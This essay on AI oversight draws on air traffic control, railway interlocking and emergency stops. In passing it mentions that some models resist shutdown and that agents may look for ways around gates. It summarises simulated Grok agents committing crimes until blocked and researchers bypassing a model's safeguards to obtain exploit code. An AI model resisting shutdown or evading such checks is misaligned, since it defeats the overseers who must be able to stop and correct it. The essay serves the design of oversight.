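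In their comments on safety, the assessors recorded no loss of separation by either agent, but the agents did fail to ensure separation, which is a stricter standard. Suppose an aircraft needs to climb through the height of another that is crossing its path. The course teaches trainees to send it first to a height 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, so that the two will stay apart even if the controller says nothing more. This makes the instruction fail-safe in the engineer's sense. A controller who let the aircraft climb straight through because the two would probably miss each other would not be ensuring separation. The assessor found six cases in which Hawk had not ensured separation in this way, and one unsafe instruction.

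Both agents would therefore have received full marks on a test that only counted losses of separation. This seems the most useful result for AI more generally, because automatic tests of agents often check only whether the task succeeded, while an experienced examiner can also see when it succeeded by luck.

Examiners are only useful if they roughly agree. At least seven instructors scored each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by the agents. The average correlation between their rankings was a moderate 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The instructors were about as consistent when scoring the agents as when scoring the trainees.

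A pass would still mean less for Hawk than for a trainee. The course is only the first stage of a controller's training, and the omitted competencies matter. Poor communication, for example, contributed to the collisions at both Überlingen and Washington. Instructors can also assume many things about a human candidate that they can't assume about a decision tree, such as that someone who handles three exercises sensibly will notice when a fourth is unlike anything in the course.

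### SMART: advice on planning

The FAA uses AI to help plan air traffic, a step removed from directing aircraft. On 21 September 2026, it began using SMART around Washington's three main airports. The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the system as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems. SMART predicts where traffic will build up and recommends routes and departure times, mostly before flights leave the gate.

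*FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) describes a system in which people decide at every step. The software combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. FAA specialists in Washington study the results and send scheduling recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia, which passes them to individual control facilities. Managers there decide whether to follow the recommendations, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated.

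On 10 November the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 centres that control en-route traffic. It reported that the system had helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. That is fewer than four flights a day in one of the country's busiest regions. The figures measure efficiency and do not show how the system affects safety.

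More than two dozen members of Congress had asked the FAA on 9 October to suspend the rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluation, staff training and oversight. They wanted details of a planned 90-day evaluation and of the standards SMART would have to meet before going nationwide. The FAA announced the extension 50 days after the launch, and Ryan notes that the announcement did not address the questions about testing and training. Rose (2026), in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, reports criticism that the $875 million programme will not solve air traffic control's bigger problems.

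The lawmakers' questions are reasonable even though SMART never communicates with pilots. Several people can stop a bad recommendation, and they usually have more than a few seconds to do it. But if they accept a forecast that turns out to be wrong, too many aircraft may arrive in one sector, and the controller who has to separate them will have had no part in the decision. Flow management was failing at Reagan National before the 2025 collision, so better flow planning could well improve safety, but the FAA hasn't published figures that would show this.

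### Supervising agents instead of aircraft

Controllers usually work minutes ahead of a conflict, while an agent can change a customer's record in well under a second. Manheim and Homewood point out that some automation, such as a car's fuel injection, is too fast for a person to supervise as it runs. But Gaube and colleagues note that aircraft can't be parked or paused in flight, whereas an agent often can. A shop could let its support agent prepare a £900 refund and hold the payment until an employee approves it. This delays the refund, and a company that bought agents to save time will be tempted to make the wait as short as possible.

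The number of agents is a harder problem. Suppose one employee supervises 200 agents, and each asks for approval six times an hour. That makes 1,200 requests an hour, or three seconds for each. The remedies from air traffic control would be to split the work among more supervisors, limit how many requests may reach one person, and let that person refuse new ones while the agents wait. These are all technically easy, but they remove much of the saving that made 200 agents attractive, which is probably why a company would rather tell the employee to work faster. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly.

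The comparison may be weakest when it comes to reliance on automation. People are bad at watching passively for long periods, and they tend to trust a machine that is usually right. Controllers avoid some of this because they still make the decisions themselves. Their safety record is therefore much weaker evidence about people who watch a machine do a job than about people who do the job with a machine's help. If something like Hawk took over giving routine instructions, the controller would be in the same position as any other supervisor of AI.

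Skills are also likely to fade. Gaube and colleagues describe a dilemma in which people who use AI get less practice at the work they need to understand to oversee the AI. When the main air traffic control systems fail, many services fall back on basic equipment that does just enough to get every aircraft on the ground, so controllers need enough practice to manage with very little help. An office that has let AI agents handle its refunds for five years may have nobody left who knows how to check one.

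Even an alert, well-practised supervisor has to be able to tell a good action from a bad one. An air traffic controller usually can, because the screen shows how a turn affects the positions, heights and speeds of a few aircraft. Some work by AI agents is similarly easy to judge, such as a refund checked by an employee with the customer's record open. A change to a large computer program is harder to judge because its effects may appear elsewhere, and Manheim and Homewood observe that even the program's developers often don't understand them. They conclude that watching such changes in real time is not meaningful oversight. Tests or a mathematical proof can do more, provided somebody has specified beforehand what the program must never do.

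## Railway interlocking: permission before movement

Railway engineers specified early on what must never happen on their lines, and over time they built those rules into their equipment.

### From minutes to blocks

The first railways kept trains apart by time. In the British practice Feather describes in *Is Lawrence Lessig's concept of "code v law" anticipated by the development ...*, staff held a train for five minutes after the previous one had left the station. For the next five minutes, they let it go with a warning to drive slowly. After ten minutes they gave it a clear signal, even though the first train might have broken down around the next bend. In 1853, after a collision at Straffan, a book advised passengers whose train stopped between stations to get out and wait beside the track.

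Drivers who guessed wrong about the train ahead could not stop in time. Even today, a British train travelling at 100 mph can need 2,041 metres to stop on level track.

The electric telegraph made it possible to space trains by distance. Once a signaller at A has sent a train towards B, no other train may follow until the signaller at B reports that the first has arrived complete, with the red lamp still on its tail. This rule, called block working, keeps the trains apart however slowly the first one moves. Railways first used the telegraph for signalling in 1844, but most resisted block working for years because they thought it would limit how many trains they could run.

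Signallers could still forget a train. On Christmas Eve 1910, at Hawes Junction in the north of England, a signaller forgot two engines waiting out of sight in the rain. He cleared his signals for an express, and 12 people died. The accident report pointed out that a track circuit could have locked the signal at red.

In a basic track circuit, a power supply puts a voltage across the two rails at one end of a block. A relay, an electrically operated switch, connects the rails at the other end. When the block is empty, current flows through the relay and holds it in the "clear" position. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the rails, so the current bypasses the relay and the relay drops to "occupied".

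If a wire or rail breaks, or the power fails, the current also fails to reach the relay, so the block reads as occupied. Trains then stop even if the block is empty, which is inconvenient but safe. If trains instead switched the current on, a broken wire would make the block look empty even when a train was there. NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) calls the underlying rule the closed-loop principle: equipment must verify every condition for a permission before giving it, and for as long as the permission lasts.

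### A junction with two signals

Where tracks join, a signaller also has to set the points correctly. In Feather's example, two tracks converge at points 3. Signal 1 controls trains from a branch, and signal 2 controls trains on the main line. The points lie "normal" for the main line and "reversed" for the branch. Engineers write the conditions for each signal in a control table, which for this junction could look like this:

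| To clear | Points 3 must lie | Track to the next signal must be | Must stay red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 (branch) | Reversed | Clear | Signal 2 |
| Signal 2 (main line) | Normal | Clear | Signal 1 |

In a mechanical interlocking, each signal or set of points has its own lever, which slides a notched metal bar. Small metal wedges sit between the bars. For example, pulling lever 2 pushes a wedge into a notch in lever 3's bar, so lever 3 cannot move. Pulling lever 3 pushes the same wedge the other way and locks lever 2. Another wedge locks lever 1, which works a signal, until the signaller has pulled lever 3. That wedge then holds lever 3 in place while the signal is clear.

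To clear both signals, lever 3 would have to be pulled and not pulled at the same time. The frame allows only four of the eight possible lever combinations: no levers pulled, 2 alone, 3 alone, or 1 and 3 together. The order in which the signaller pulls the levers makes no difference. A software interlocking applies the same table to commands, so it rejects a request to clear signal 2 while the points are reversed.

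The equipment has to check the position of the points as well as the lever. At Lichfield in 1946, a stone jammed the mechanism, so when the signaller moved the lever, a connecting rod bent and the points did not move. A detector kept one signal red, but an earlier signal depended only on the levers and turned green. The driver of a fish train probably missed the red signal after seeing the green one, and ran into a passenger train standing at the platform.

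### Rules built into equipment

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in *Code* that law, social norms, markets and architecture (how a thing is built) all regulate behaviour. A speed bump, for example, slows drivers who would ignore a speed limit. Lessig was writing about the internet, but Feather argues that railways had worked this way since the nineteenth century. Their rulebooks served as law for the staff, and engineers gradually turned the rules into mechanisms. One rule forbade a signaller to send a train before the next signal box had accepted it. Engineers later added a bolt that locks the signal lever until the acceptance arrives, and locks it again after one train.

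The market was slow to adopt interlocking. Government inspectors had encouraged it since about 1860, but in 1873 only 40% of the connections on passenger lines were interlocked, although many large companies were paying healthy dividends. The figure had reached 90% by 1889, when a runaway excursion train killed 78 people near Armagh. Parliament then empowered the government to order railways to install interlocking. Feather describes this, in Lessig's terms, as law regulating code.

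Building a rule into equipment can create new problems. After a collision at Welwyn Garden City in 1935, an inspector proposed a device that stops a signaller from accepting a second train until the first has passed through the section. But if someone cancels the first train, the section stays locked. The signaller can override the lock by winding a handle for about two minutes, which gives them time to think and makes a hasty override unpleasant. A similar delay might suit AI systems, where staff will sometimes have good reason to override a refusal but could get used to clicking "approve anyway".

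### Proving that an interlocking is safe

A large station has too many combinations to check by hand, so engineers use software to prove that the interlocking is safe. The small railway in *Why does it fail?* has eight routes. A safe route must be reserved for a train, have its points set correctly, be free of other trains, and not overlap another reserved route. A green signal must always lead into a safe route.

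Let P describe the interlocking, D the railway around it, and R the requirement. To prove that R follows from P and D, the software searches for a counterexample, a combination of inputs that makes P ∧ D ∧ ¬R ("P and D and not R") true. Here, that would be a green signal leading into an unsafe route. If none exists, the interlocking meets the requirement in every situation the description covers, whereas ordinary testing covers only the situations somebody tries.

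In the example, signal 21 leads to track 1 or track 2, depending on the points. The software can prove that the original design is safe. When the check on track 1 is removed, the software finds a counterexample in which the signal is green, the points lead to track 1 and track 1 is occupied. The paper's method traces this to the missing check, but it also lists some irrelevant facts, such as that the points do not lead to track 2. Picking out the real fault takes someone who understands what the railway is for. An interlocking that kept every signal red would also pass the proof, although no train could move.

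The proof assumes that the track layout is correct and that the reported positions of trains and points are accurate. At Farnley Junction in 1977, a new power supply had its connections the wrong way round. A command to set the points one way moved them the other way, and the same reversed voltage made them appear to have moved correctly. A signal cleared and two trains collided, which a proof about the interlocking's logic would not have prevented.

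The example does not model train movement. The proof shows when a signal may be green, but not that drivers will stop at a red one or that their brakes will work. It also covers only one instant at a time, so it does not show that the points will stay in place until the train has passed. The paper suggests extending the method to sequences of events.

The requirement may also be incomplete. At Birmingham New Street, engineers converted a siding into a dead-end platform but updated only one of the two circuits that controlled a signal. In 2004 that signal showed a double yellow to a train entering the platform, when the rules required a single yellow, which warns the driver to expect a red signal next. The route was set correctly, so a requirement that covers only when a train may enter a route, and not how much warning the driver needs, would not catch this error.

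### Fort Totten, 2009

On 22 June 2009, a train on Washington's Metrorail system ran into a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The track circuit had failed to detect the stationary train. Engineers call this a wrong-side failure, a signalling fault that shows "clear" when the line is unsafe.

Metrorail's track circuits sent a coded signal through the rails from a transmitter to a receiver. The control system treated a block as vacant if the receiver picked up the signal and as occupied if a train's wheels diverted it. It used these readings to send each train a permitted speed, which dropped to zero when the train ahead was too close.

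Five days before the collision, a crew replaced the part that fed the signal into the rails on one 738-foot track circuit. To get the circuit working again, they raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%. At that setting, the transmitter also produced stray pulses, which reached the receiver through the metal equipment racks instead of the rails. The pulses had the right timing and enough strength to register as the real signal, so the circuit could show as vacant while a train stood on it.

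The crew leader told investigators that the crew had tested the circuit at three points, using an electrical connection across the rails to imitate a train's wheels, and that it had worked each time. Investigators could not confirm this from the recorded data. The crew watched two trains pass and thought the circuit had detected both, but according to the records it missed the first. The circuit also kept switching between "vacant" and "occupied" with no train there. Staff opened a work order, but nobody acted on it before the collision. Later that day, other technicians tested the circuit at one end, where it still worked, and concluded it was safe.

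For five days the control system stopped detecting almost every train that entered the circuit. Each train's permitted speed dropped to zero, but the train coasted onto the next circuit, where the system detected it again. The NTSB found no record of any operator reporting the problem, and the control centre, which received about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week, did not act on the fault.

On the afternoon of the collision, train 214 entered the circuit at only about 25 mph because of congestion ahead, and stopped entirely inside it. Train 112 had also stopped, further back. The system no longer detected train 214, so it commanded train 112 to travel at 55 mph. Train 112 accelerated towards a train that its operator could not see around the curve. She applied the emergency brake, but too late. The system was still sending the 55 mph command when the trains collided. She and eight passengers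 died.

The control system had followed its rules, but on false information. Its designers had planned for a missing signal, so a broken wire would have kept train 112 where it was, but they had not planned for a false signal. The NTSB notes that fail-safe design depends on foreseeing every catastrophic failure, and that a 1980 safety analysis of Metrorail had not examined track circuit faults. The part of the system that set speeds also kept no record of where trains had been, so it could not detect that one had disappeared.

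There had been a warning in 2005, when a circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect two stopped trains in turn. The operators of the trains behind had to brake by hand and estimated that they stopped about 50 and 20 feet short. Engineers never established the cause, but they issued a bulletin requiring technicians to test the middle of each circuit as well as the transmitter end. That test would have revealed the fault at Fort Totten, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about it. Investigators later tested the old Rosslyn equipment and found similar stray pulses. Records showed that the Rosslyn circuit had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least 1988.

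### A gate for AI agents

The AI counterpart of an interlocking is a gate, a program separate from the AI model. When the agent requests an action, the gate carries it out only if every condition on a list holds at that moment. The gate is like the wedge between the levers, whereas an instruction in the agent's prompt is like a rule in the signaller's rulebook. The gate protects mainly against mistakes, and an agent may look for ways around it.

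*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested gates of this kind in a simulated town. The town's ten agents all used the same Grok model and had 39 tools for activities such as talking, working and voting. Four of the tools let them commit crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. The researchers based the town on Emergence World, an earlier simulation in which a Grok-run town had lost all ten agents within four days. They chose Grok as the hardest case. In the gated conditions, each action was a signed entry in a record, and a fixed rule decided whether to accept it. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and completed 79 main runs across four studies.

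In eight runs across the first two studies, a strict rule blocked all four crime tools. It stopped 124 attempts, and the agents committed no crimes. In the second study, agents without any enforcement committed 191 crimes in five runs. Signing actions without checking them made no meaningful difference.

The design guarantees the zero, as the paper acknowledges, because a refused action cannot take effect. The strict rule is cruder than an interlocking because it always refuses these actions, like a signal kept permanently red. Another version was closer to a control table. It allowed each type of crime up to a limit, so whether it permitted an action depended on what had already happened. No run exceeded its limits. In one run, agents used up their allowance for intimidation and turned to punching, which suggests that a table has to cover every harmful action, not only the most common one.

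Punishment after the event worked less well. In the third study, 92% of reported crimes could be proved using the signed record, compared with 42% when agents relied on witnesses. There were 118 crimes with the signed record and 154 without it, but punished agents typically offended again within one simulated hour. One agent, instructed in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict", committed 86% of the crimes, so this is mostly a test of whether punishment deters one very unusual agent.

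The fourth study divided the agents among three organisations, one of which ran the gate and kept the log. When that organisation was honest, there were no crimes. The researchers then programmed it to cheat by letting its own agents through, deleting their crimes from the log and making false accusations. Its agents committed 71 crimes, and it upheld none of the 42 genuine complaints but all 55 false ones. When the researchers repeated the cheating but had each organisation keep its own copy of the record and check the others' actions, there were no crimes and none of the false accusations succeeded.

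The shared record was useful only when the operator was dishonest. A company whose agents work entirely on its own systems could probably manage with a simpler gate. All three authors also had an interest in the result, since they helped design the technology they tested. The agents had no way to attack that technology, and the studies did not measure how much useful work such rules would prevent.

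### A control table for a database change

Suppose the manager of an online shop asks an agent to "clear out the old accounts". The agent proposes to delete 1,200 customer accounts from the production database, the live one that the shop runs on. A control table for the deletion might look like this:

| Condition | Check | Can a machine decide? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may delete customer accounts | Look up its ID in the list of permissions | Yes |
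| An authorised employee approved this exact command within the past hour | Compare the command with the signed approval | Yes |
| No other program is changing these accounts | Lock them until the deletion is finished | Yes |
| The command affects no more than 1,200 accounts | Count them before making the deletion final | Yes |
| A recent backup can restore the accounts | Restore them on a test machine | Yes |
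| None of the accounts has an unpaid order | Search the order records | Only if the records are correct |
| The customers have finished with their accounts | Look at when they last logged in | No, this is only a clue |
| The deletion serves the manager's purpose | No reliable check | No |

If a check returns no result, the gate should block the action, just as a track circuit with a broken wire shows the track as occupied. Blocking is usually safe here because the accounts stay unchanged.

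A gate can still fail as the track circuit did at Fort Totten. A log might record last night's backup as successful when the file is empty, so the table requires a trial restoration, much as testing the middle of the track circuit would have revealed what a test at one end missed. Similarly, the gate can confirm that an employee approved the command but not that the employee read it.

The deletion may be a mistake even if it passes every machine check. The manager may have wanted only a shorter mailing list, and the shop's accountant may need the old accounts next month. Hyland-Wood and colleagues distinguish between meanings that a rule can always decide, such as which tool an agent used and how often, and those it cannot, such as whether a message misleads its reader. The manager's purpose is of the second kind. Another AI model could judge whether the deletion fits the request, and it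 might usually be right, but its judgment could also be wrong, so it would not give the kind of guarantee that the junction's control table does.

The claim that AI can be made as safe as a junction seems right for some individual actions, but not for an agent's behaviour as a whole. Complexity is only part of the reason, since a large station is complex too. An interlocking, like an air traffic controller, can do its job without knowing the purpose of a journey. If the line is clear, it can safely send the York train to Leeds, although this will inconvenience the passengers. An agent, however, often causes harm simply by doing the wrong task.

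### AI in railway signalling

Railway standards discourage the use of AI in safety equipment. They grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), with the strictest requirements at SIL 4. *Digital Train Control* (Erskine and Milburn, 2019) reported that guidance in the general standard IEC 61508 advised against AI above SIL 1. Gabler and Hiremath report in *Missing the Mark?* that EN 50716, the 2023 European standard for railway software, marks AI as "Not Recommended" in SIL-rated systems. They also say that deep learning cannot meet a requirement in the earlier railway standard, EN 50128, that source code be "readable, understandable and testable".

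Gabler and Hiremath knew of no interlocking that used AI and found it difficult to see how it would help. They saw more scope for AI in choosing routes, with a conventional interlocking checking each request. An AI agent can be arranged the same way, with a separate system checking each action before the agent takes it.

Even a very reliable interlocking might eventually accept an unsafe request if the AI keeps making them. Suppose it wrongly accepts one in a million. An agent that makes one unsafe request an hour would get one through about once a century on average, but an agent that makes one every second would do so in less than two weeks.

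Gabler and Hiremath suggest testing whether the AI makes fewer than one unsafe request per 1,000 hours, or adding a second, independent check before the interlocking. Another option is to switch the AI off if the interlocking rejects more than one of its requests in 24 hours, although human controllers would then have to do the work, and they might not be safer. Operators of AI agents could count refusals in the same way. In one run of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' fourth study, the gate refused 93 attempted crimes in two simulated days.

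## Stopping a train, and stopping an AI system

An interlocking can keep a train from starting, but it is little help if something goes wrong on board once the train is moving. Someone then has to stop the train, and the stopped train becomes an obstacle for the next one.

Around midnight on 17 April 1948, a Glasgow-to-London express stopped near Winsford, in Cheshire, because someone had pulled the communication cord. The guard spent several minutes going through the carriages. The crew then laid explosive warning signals on the track, but too late, and a mail train ran into the express. A news report, *RAIL DISASTER IN ENGLAND STRANGELY CAUSED*, reported 25 dead and 34 injured. Hansard's *Safety Measures* records the minister telling Parliament that, in the inspecting officer's view, pulling the cord should not have led to an accident. Block working is supposed to hold the second train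 back whatever made the first one stop, and the explosives were a backup for when it failed.

### Detonators

Crews clipped these small explosive charges, called detonators, to the rail, and a passing wheel set them off. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, which Perez quotes, the guard at the back of a stopped train had to walk back immediately for at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he came to a signal box first. He laid one detonator at a quarter of a mile, one at half a mile, and three, ten yards apart, at the full distance. The 1933 rule book kept the same distances.

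A driver who heard the bang had to stop and then go on cautiously. If no other signal followed, the driver had to treat its absence as a danger signal, much as a track circuit with no current shows its block as occupied.

Many people could give the warning, since drivers, guards, gatekeepers and the men who signalled in fog all had to carry detonators on duty. Railways could allow this because a mistaken warning mostly caused delays.

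As trains got faster they needed more room to stop, and the guard's walk became too long. Crews now radio or telephone the signaller. They can also clip a wire across the two rails, which makes the track circuit show a train there and turns the signals behind it red without anyone deciding to.

### Holland Park, 2013

Passengers got less direct control. From 1868, British law required trains to give them a way to contact the crew, but not a way to apply the brakes. On current trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform, where people can get off. This also limits the harm from false alarms. One British operator counted 219 malicious ones in 2018.

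On 25 August 2013, staff at Notting Hill Gate station in London reported a burning smell from an Underground train. A colleague telephoned the next station, Holland Park, to ask for someone to investigate, but nobody did. The driver didn't know about the smell and set off again. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014) reports that the train had moved about five metres when a passenger pulled an alarm. Most of the train was still at the platform, so the emergency brake came on, as designed.

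The doors stayed locked, and passengers set off seven alarms in just under three minutes. When the driver asked over the intercom what was wrong, they shouted that there was a fire. Within two minutes, people began climbing out over the barriers between carriages. About 13 people, including children, got out this way before a member of station staff opened one set of doors and the driver opened the rest. The driver had 20 years' experience but no training in handling several alarms at once. The smoke came from an electrical fault in a motor. *Investigators Recommend Changes After Holland Park Evacuation* (Thornley, 2014) reports that the passengers were at virtually no risk from fire but could have fallen between the carriages onto the track.

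The stopped train was safe only while the passengers stayed inside, and nobody gave them a reason to stay. Meanwhile, another train was stuck in the tunnel behind it.

London Underground then reviewed how alarms reach the driver. The rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, received an account of a specialist's assessment of the driver's controls, and the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Recommendation(s) Status* lists the recommendation as implemented by the end of 2015. But in May 2023 smoke entered a train leaving Clapham Common, someone pulled an alarm, and the train stopped with two of its six carriages in the tunnel. The Branch's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024) estimates that about 100 of the 500 passengers climbed out. The Branch found that staff still lacked the procedures and training to manage a crowd that was quickly growing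 more afraid, and thought London Underground might not have fully applied and retained what it learned at Holland Park.

### Four questions about any stop

Perez argues that stopping an AI system depends as much on law and institutions as on engineering, and that talk of a "kill switch" treats it as an engineering problem. Lawmakers have to settle what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. At Holland Park the brakes worked and passengers were entitled to use them. The failure was in whose knowledge counted, because what the passengers knew did not lead anyone to open the doors in time.

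Perez puts these questions to four technologies:

| | What can be stopped | Who may stop it | On what evidence | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | The whole machine, at once and usually safely | Anyone present | A danger people can see | Anyone's |
| Process plant | The process, in a set order | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Instrument readings beyond limits set in advance | That of trained operators and officials |
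| Railway | One train, in coordination with those around it | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers respond | Conditions in the rule book, once word reaches someone who can act | That of passengers and staff |
| AI agent | Parts of the system, in several places | Developer, user company and infrastructure firms, each for its own part | Mostly the firm's own judgment | Divided among developer, user company and individual users |

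Even stopping an escalator is harder than it looks. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of one at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

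Stopping a chemical plant can itself be dangerous. Cutting the power abruptly may cause the gas release that operators were trying to prevent, so they have to shut the plant down in sequence. The worker who notices the danger often isn't allowed to order a shutdown. California's refinery rules therefore let any employee recommend one and give the operator in charge the authority to order it.

There is no single place to stop an AI agent. The model only produces text requesting an action, and a separate program carries out the action. Perez lists six places to intervene: the model, the program's connections to tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different firms usually control them. If the developer stops the model from answering, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the company using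 the agent cuts off one tool, the program may try another. The firm that can act may also know very little about the agent, as when Hugging Face shut out intruding agents in July 2026 without knowing whose they were.

Some models resist being shut down. But the program is ordinary software, so whoever controls its accounts can cancel its passwords whatever the model outputs.

### How often people stop harmful AI

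To find out what happens in practice, Perez used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of 1,480 reported harms and near-harms. Perez set 80 incidents aside to develop the coding rules and had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code the other 1,400. The models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and what could have stopped it. Where they disagreed, Perez applied rules fixed in advance or reviewed the incident personally. Perez then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

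Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these cases, or 80%. Of the 241 stops, companies made 76 themselves, government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers made 34 by cutting off the system. The remaining 32 were automatic kill-switch stops.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have used an existing stop but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but either legal authority (506 cases) or technology (126) was missing. The split depended heavily on the type of harm. Legal authority was the missing element in 92% of economic harms, 90% of harms to society and 83% of harms from information, but in only 20% of physical harms. For agents, the figure was 14%.

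The 80% figure is easy to misread. A company that withdraws a product after the harm is done does not count as having stopped the harm. In one incident, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry, killing the Tesla's driver, and there was almost no time for anyone to intervene. Harms that someone quietly prevented are also less likely to reach the database.

The finding about legal authority is weaker. Under one coding rule, deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms counted as a legal gap, because the main thing missing was a duty to take the material down. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If those 249 counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%. Perez acknowledges that the result depends on this choice, and that reliably screening such content before it spreads is not technically feasible. The two models also agreed in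 only 60% of incidents on whether a stop was possible.

The study provides even less evidence about software agents. Technology was missing in 30 of the 35 agent cases with a gap, but 15 of those 30 involved vehicles and eight involved robots. Only six involved software agents, too few to show what usually goes wrong when a company tries to stop an agent that handles its refunds.

### Stop buttons in law

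Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, and only three of those apply to an AI system while it is running.

The best known is the EU's AI Act. Providers of high-risk systems must let the person overseeing the system interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state, which the Act does not define. A company using the system must suspend it if it has reason to think that following the provider's instructions creates a risk. Public authorities can have a system withdrawn from the market, but they have no power to press the stop button.

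In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the firm must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the government can only recommend that firms build the shutdown function, so a firm could receive an order it cannot carry out. Vietnam's more complete law requires developers to fix, suspend or recall the system after a serious incident, and allows the authorities to order a suspension.

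The other binding provisions mostly concern services and content. China's regulators can suspend a service whose provider refuses to correct violations. In California, a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-made content. Twelve American states regulate companion chatbots, but none requires the chatbot to end a conversation with a user in crisis. The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying the development or release of a dangerous model, but not for halting one already in use.

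### Grounding an aircraft and withdrawing a model

Regulators have stopped a whole class of machines before. After two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, Europe followed on 12 March, and the FAA on 13 March, though nobody had yet established the cause. The FAA's order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

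The order set no date for the aircraft's return. The FAA lifted the order twenty months later, after a directive had specified the repairs each aircraft needed before flying again. Because the problem was how flight-control software interacted with a sensor and with the pilots, Boeing had to change the software and airlines had to retrain their crews. Perez thinks AI law most lacks this sequence of halt, repair, checking and conditional return.

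The closest AI case began on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. A version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, went only to selected cyber-defenders. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June ordering the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models. The letter gave no details of the danger. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

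Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the cause. Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same. It trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and government researchers tested it. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with the new filter, which also blocked harmless programming requests more often than before.

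Both stops worked in that the aircraft stayed on the ground and the models went offline, and both ended after a repair. But the FAA had two crashes to justify its order, and it published the order and the conditions for returning the aircraft to service. The export-control directive remains unpublished, and the public knows the evidence mainly from Anthropic, which had an interest in calling the danger minor. Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power, but wanted the law to set out a "transparent, fair, clear" process.

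Waiting for an accident before withdrawing a model that might help someone attack a power grid would be a poor rule, so the government's weaker evidence does not by itself make the order wrong. The secrecy is harder to defend, because other developers could not learn from the order what would get their own models withdrawn or what they would have to fix to get them back into use.

The June order has no obvious counterpart to the FAA's allowance for aircraft in the air. Google Cloud advertises Fable 5 for agents that work for days at a time, so an immediate withdrawal could interrupt many of them mid-job.

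### A safe state for an agent

Suppose a shop recalls 500 kettles and has an AI agent refund each customer and then send an email. Somebody stops the agent after 300 refunds and 250 emails, with 20 more payments waiting at the bank. If the shop stops only the model, the 20 payments will still go out. If it cuts the power, it may lose the list of customers who have been paid. If an employee later restarts the job from the beginning, 300 people will get their money twice.

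In a reasonable safe state, the agent could start nothing new, the shop would know which steps were finished for each customer, and someone would have either cancelled the waiting payments or let them through. Fifty customers would have an unexplained £30 for a day or two, which is harmless. But if the agent had been moving patients' prescriptions from one hospital system to another, the same halt could leave some prescriptions in neither. The safe state depends on the task, which is probably one reason legislators have not defined it.

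Standards for industrial machinery distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to rest first. Agents seem to need both kinds of stop. Ordinarily, an agent serving a shop's customers could finish with the current customer and then halt, much as a train with an alarm sounding runs on to the next platform. If the agent is paying a fraudster, though, the shop should cancel its passwords immediately and clean up afterwards. Whoever stops the agent has to choose between the two quickly, and a regulator who has never seen the task is badly placed to do so. The designers can help by marking points in the job where the agent can stop without leaving anything half done.

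Someone also has to keep the agent stopped. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and applied too few hand brakes. The air brakes were also holding the train, but they needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as the railway's instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. A stopped agent's program may also start again on another server, or a scheduled task may restart it the next morning. Cancelling the agent's passwords works like a hand brake, because the cancellation stays in effect without further effort.

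### Perez's reforms

Perez would require every firm that controls one of the six places to maintain a working way to stop the agent there. Before deployment, the firms would also have to agree on a binding plan for using these stops together. The first requirement seems well founded, since ordering a firm to stop an agent is useless if the firm has no way to do it. The joint plan is harder to imagine. A railway company knows which signal boxes adjoin its line, but an agent may choose its tools as it goes, from firms in several countries that have never heard of one another.

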